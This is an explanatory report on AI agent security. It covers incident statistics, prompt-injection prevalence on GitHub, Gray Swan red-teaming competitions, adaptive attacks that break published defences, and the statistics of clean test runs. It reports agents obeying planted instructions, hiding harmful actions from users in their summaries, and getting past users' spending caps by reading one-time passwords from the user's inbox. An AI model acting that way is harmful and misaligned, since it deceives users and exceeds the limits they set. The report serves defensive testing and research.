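Accidents are easier to notice than attacks, so Wang and colleagues' 62 of 72 is weak evidence that companies should worry much more about accidents. A deleted database can stop a business within minutes, whereas a copied document stays where it was. Suppose agents cause 100 accidental deletions and attackers use agents for 100 thefts. If the public hears about 60 of the deletions and 10 of the thefts, 86% of the known incidents will have no attacker, although the true share is half.

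Companies also decide what to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect what the two companies publish and are weak evidence of whose agents behave worse. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the industry has no standard way to report agents' security failures. A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed one that would require participating companies to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records. Near misses are even harder to count, because no widely used system collects them for AI.

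Selection can also work in the other direction, because security companies and researchers look hard for prompt injection and benefit from publishing it. A large confirmed theft would therefore attract far more attention than another deleted test folder. They have published many demonstrations, yet few victims have been documented. This is real evidence that successful attacks were uncommon up to late 2026, at least those large enough to be noticed.

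The low number may mean only that few attackers have tried. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. They looked for text that the site hides from human readers but passes to AI agents. Only 43 items were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. Both researchers work for Radware, a security company, so they had no obvious reason to understate the threat. The count omits attacks written in visible text.

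Those few attackers had often prepared carefully. More than half of the attacks targeted the agents that a project's own maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automatic checks, the kind of agent that was exploited at Cline. One in five attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields. Hidden text addressed to AI systems more than doubled as a share of new items between June and September 2026, but most of it came from projects coordinating their own agents, so the growth is not evidence of a wave of attacks. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Every attack failed when they removed hidden comments from the text before the models read it.

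Khodayari and colleagues and Google searched ordinary websites and also found little serious effort by attackers. But accidents increase roughly in proportion to agent use, while the number of attacks depends on what attackers can gain. If more agents can spend money or publish software, attacks could become common within months, and there would be little warning from the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

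Current models' resistance to planted text may not protect them from other kinds of attack. In Wang and colleagues' replications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, compared with 26% of sessions without an attacker. But when the attacker supplied a malicious tool or software package, the five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious installer in all three of its main sessions because the user had asked it to install the package. Across all kinds of attack, three of the five models did slightly more harm with an attacker than without one.

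## 2025 to 2026: what security tests of AI systems can find

The vendor of the dental clinic's agent probably tests its software already. A conventional security tester scans the code for known flaws, tries to log in without a password and checks whether one clinic can open another's records. These tests could have caught several faults behind recent losses, including Two Sigma's open database and PocketOS's overly permissive token. They are much less likely to reveal that the agent will delete a patient database when a receptionist asks it to merge duplicates. Detecting that behavior requires *AI-specific security testing*, which examines how an AI system behaves under attack and under ordinary hazards.

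### What conventional tests miss

An AI agent given the same request twice may delete records in one run and leave them alone in the next. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against some model, and many of them failed on a second try against the same model. A programmer can usually confirm a repair to an ordinary program by retrying the input that broke it, but one clean run is weak evidence that a repair to an agent worked.

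Attacks in plain language are also hard to recognise. A scanner can look for fragments of database code in a web form because honest visitors rarely type them, but a sentence asking the agent to send an invoice to a new address could come from a thief or from the clinic's accountant. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker aimed to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, both routine actions for an email assistant.

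Conventional testers mostly look for ways to get into a system without permission, but an agent often already has permission. When Wang and colleagues recreated the Medicare incident, agents entered the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with a login saved in the browser. An access log would probably have recorded only a valid user's login.

### Tests for the failures on record

The incidents since 2018 suggest at least six kinds of test. For the clinic's agent, they might look like this:

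| What to test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions (Cline, Grok's wallet) | Sends the clinic emails and forms that contain hidden requests, with a dummy payment account attached | The agent pays, deletes or discloses something for a stranger |
| Corrupted data (Unity) | Adds false records to a copy of the data that the system learns from or searches | The outputs change and no alarm goes off |
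| Access to parameters (Two Sigma) | Uses an ordinary employee's account to change a threshold, a prompt or a model setting | The live system uses the new value without approval |
| Ordinary hazards (Replit, PocketOS) | Sets routine tasks in a copy of production, complete with failed credentials and shared databases | The agent destroys or exposes data |
| Human handling of alerts (Kenwood, DataTalks.Club) | Mixes staged alerts and dangerous approval requests into a normal working day | Staff approve the command, miss a real danger or act on a cancelled alert |
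| Containment (Hugging Face) | Tries to reach an outside server from the test environment, then stages an escape | The connection works, or nobody halts the test in time |

The tester should check the database and the payment account directly after each run, as Wang and colleagues did. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the agent's final reply hid what had happened, because a receptionist who gets a normal-looking summary has no reason to investigate. The tester should also record how much ordinary work the agent completes, since an agent that refused every email would pass the first test without doing anything useful.

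An average across different harms can hide the important ones. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent on five malicious tasks, and the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. But the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A clinic would care far more about the ransom attack, even if the agent rarely carried it out.

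Testing people is more awkward. True alerts can be so rare that staff might wait years for one, so a manager has to stage alerts to find out whether they would respond properly. The drill has to include everyone who receives the alert. At Kenwood, a drill limited to the safety office would have found no problems. It would also have needed to involve the principal and the school's police officer, with the local precinct warned in advance.

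### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the vendor runs its agent 300 times in a copy of the clinic's system and nothing harmful happens. If the agent does harm with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

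An agent that does harm in one run in 100 would pass this test about one time in 20. If the clinic's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, each comparable to a test run, a 1% rate means 20 harmful actions a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs are too few to establish that.

Under the rule of dividing three by the number of clean runs, the vendor would need 6,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one harmful action a day, and about 2.2 million to bring it down to one a year. That many runs might be affordable for a quick check of a single reply, but hardly for long tasks in a realistic copy of a clinic's system.

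The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble what the agent will meet in use, which is doubtful when someone is choosing the inputs to cause harm. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on a browser agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's test scenarios. The success rate of real attacks could still be as high as 2.3% if they were a random draw from the same pool, and the test would set no limit on the success rate of a more skilled attacker. Willison (2026) made this point about another experiment, in which 6,000 attacks had failed. Training models to resist injection seemed to him to make attacks much harder, but he still advised against using a language model where irreversible damage could result.

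### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker who can send another email after each failure needs only one success. If an attack works once in 100 tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Repeated attempts against real models usually succeed less often than this formula predicts. The table compares the prediction with published results for several versions of Claude. The results for the oldest model come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the two newest from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

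| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The gap probably exists because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. Its average success rate is 1%, but after 100 tries it will have worked in only about 43% of situations. CAISI found something similar when it repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one try at each task would almost certainly have succeeded.

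An attacker can do better than these figures by using each failure to improve the wording. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims. At a success rate of 0.2%, one email to each of 1,000 clinics would compromise two of them on average, and no clinic would see more than one attempt.

Even with Anthropic's extra protections switched on, Opus 4.6 failed within 200 attack attempts in 57.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without those protections. A vendor therefore can't assume that a result from one kind of agent applies to another, even if both run on the same model.

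### What the red-teaming competitions found

*Red teaming* means having people or programs try to make a system fail. The largest published red-teaming exercise for AI agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform belonging to Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, in areas such as finance, health care and customer support. The agents had rules to follow and simulated tools to use, and the contestants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American governments' AI institutes handled appeals.

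Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke every type of rule at least once. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%. Planting an instruction in material the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, while typing it into the chat worked in 5.7%. The contestants chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a vendor who tests its agent only by chatting with it will underestimate the danger from instructions planted in strangers' emails.

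The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the simulated jobs after one attempt, and most did so in nearly all of them after ten. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up competition that Gray Swan held with a harder goal. Over three weeks, 464 people tried to plant instructions that would make an agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several developers of the tested models sponsored the competition and had employees among the paper's authors. However, contestants again saw only anonymous labels for the models, and the published results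 are unflattering to most of the sponsors' models.

The results for Opus 4.5 show how far a success rate depends on what the tester counts.

| Measure for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all contestants' attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Share of attacks already proven against some model that succeeded | 2.5% |
| Share of "very strong" attacks in Gray Swan's separate benchmark that succeeded on one try | 4.7% |
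| Share of competition scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) |

The first and last figures are both accurate, but they give different impressions of the risk. The first is low partly because it includes clumsy attempts. The last is high partly because contestants made 12,000 attempts on the model, could see the whole conversation into which they were planting text, and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker who emails a clinic knows much less, and Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them easier to attack.

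The most worrying result is that attacks can carry over from one model to another. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker could therefore develop a method against one product and use it on many others, so a company can't assume that switching to another developer's model will protect it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that the differences between models were still large enough for buyers to consider.

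Gray Swan repeated the competition several times during 2026, most recently in August. Later models have done much better on its benchmark. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, published these figures in its safety report. Its competitors have published less. When VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in 2026, OpenAI's included a single score for known attacks on one kind of tool, and Google's included no prompt-injection results.

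A newer contest may reveal more about agents in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week public challenge that pays people to attack the software that companies actually put around their models. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

### Defences that work until someone studies them

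Running a fixed list of known attacks takes few resources and is a good way to check whether an update has brought back an old weakness. It is a poor measure of a defence, because the defence's designer has often seen the list, and a real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get forbidden content out of a model. For most of these defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used *adaptive* attacks. In these, a program or a person proposes an attack, sees how the defended system responds, and revises the attack until it works. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

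Two of the defences change the text that the model receives. One marks which parts to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows the request. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks succeeded, but an automated search for attacks raised the success rate above 95% for both defences. A red-teaming contest with more than 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

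CAISI had reached a similar result in January 2025 with an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using one set of tasks and tested them on a separate set. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. It also worked on simulated banking, travel and messaging systems that they had not used to design it.

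Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much an attacker would need to break it. A thief who gets no response to an email can't run thousands of trials against the clinic's agent, but he may be able to buy the same agent from the vendor and practise on his own copy. An insurer that receives a report of "0% attack success" should ask who wrote the attacks and whether they knew how the defence worked.

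### What the guidance advises and what the law requires

CAISI's lessons from its 2025 tests are among the most specific official advice on how to run such tests. CAISI recommends extending shared tests as new risks appear, designing attacks for the particular system, reporting results for each malicious task separately and allowing repeated attempts. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that NIST's broader guide to the risks of generative AI recommends red teaming and treats prompt injection as an information-security risk. In April 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents. None of these documents requires private companies to test anything.

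OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a list of the ten main risks of AI agents. Kumar and colleagues matched all 451 registry records within the list's scope to at least one of the ten. The list is therefore a reasonable checklist for deciding what to test, although broad categories are easy to match. It does not specify how many runs are enough or what failure rate is acceptable, so a vendor that says it has "tested against OWASP" may have tested for each risk only once.

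Legal duties to test are narrower. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial tests, but this duty covers the model, not the clinic's combination of tools, passwords and patient emails. Older laws can apply without mentioning AI. The SEC, for example, penalised Two Sigma for failing to fix a known weakness. If the clinic sued the vendor for negligence, it could also cite published guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

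### Whether access limits make model tests unnecessary

Amazon's reply to the reports about Kiro implies a serious objection to this testing. If narrower permissions would have prevented the damage whatever the agent did, a company might do better to spend its money on permissions, backups and confirmation steps than on tests.

The objection is persuasive for irreversible actions, because the vendor would need millions of clean runs to show that its agent deletes a database less than once a year, whereas removing the agent's permission to delete databases takes a few minutes. Many researchers who test models agree. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise enforcing critical rules with ordinary code outside the model. In Wang and colleagues' replications, software that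 tracked where data came from and where it was going prevented harm as completely as asking the user to confirm. Checks that only matched the wording of an action did worse, because rephrased attacks got past them.

Spending caps can fail too. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale studied AI agents whose users had set them. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), nine of the ten models tested got around the users' policies and lifted the caps when they had access to one-time passwords sent to the user's email. A one-time password is meant to show that the account holder approves, which it can't do if the agent can open the account holder's inbox. A reviewer who assessed the spending cap and the email access separately could easily have approved both. The study demonstrated a vulnerability, but there is no known victim. It also counted models,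 so it doesn't show how often any one of them would lift a cap. The remedy is to send the code to a device that the agent can't read.

The evidence for confirmation steps is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues saw no harm in 135 sessions with confirmation, but by the same rule of three, the true rate could still be about 2%. Their simulated user also never got tired. If the clinic's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 5% need approval, the receptionist gets 100 requests, or one every five minutes. She will probably start approving them without reading them, as engineers sometimes do with far fewer.

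Restoring a deleted database from a backup is possible, but a backup can't undo the theft of a patient file. Limiting a system's permissions also does little to prevent errors in outputs it has to produce, such as Air Canada's answers about fares or Zillow's prices, so the company has to measure how often those outputs are wrong.

The sensible order is to remove every permission the agent doesn't need, test whether these limits hold, and then spend the rest of the testing budget on harms they can't prevent. For the clinic, that would mean blocking deletion, checking whether the agent can get around the block with a password it finds elsewhere, and then measuring how often it attaches the wrong allergy note to a patient.

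### Whether testing reduces losses

The evidence that AI-specific tests prevent losses is indirect. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models, and newer models are harder to attack. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attacks' success rate within 15 tries fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. The competitions may well have contributed, but Anthropic changed many other things between the two models. A lower success rate on a benchmark also doesn't show that losses fell, particularly when so few losses from planted instructions are on record.

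Incident reports can't show how well safeguards work. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate this, and they left safeguards out of their statistical analysis because the public sources describe too few of them adequately.

An insurer could get better evidence on whether testing agents reduces losses by offering free tests to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing the two halves' claims a year later. Simply comparing customers who already test with those who don't would mislead, because companies that pay for tests are probably also more careful about passwords and backups. If one in 100 customers normally suffers a loss each year and testing halves that rate, the insurer would need about 4,700 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
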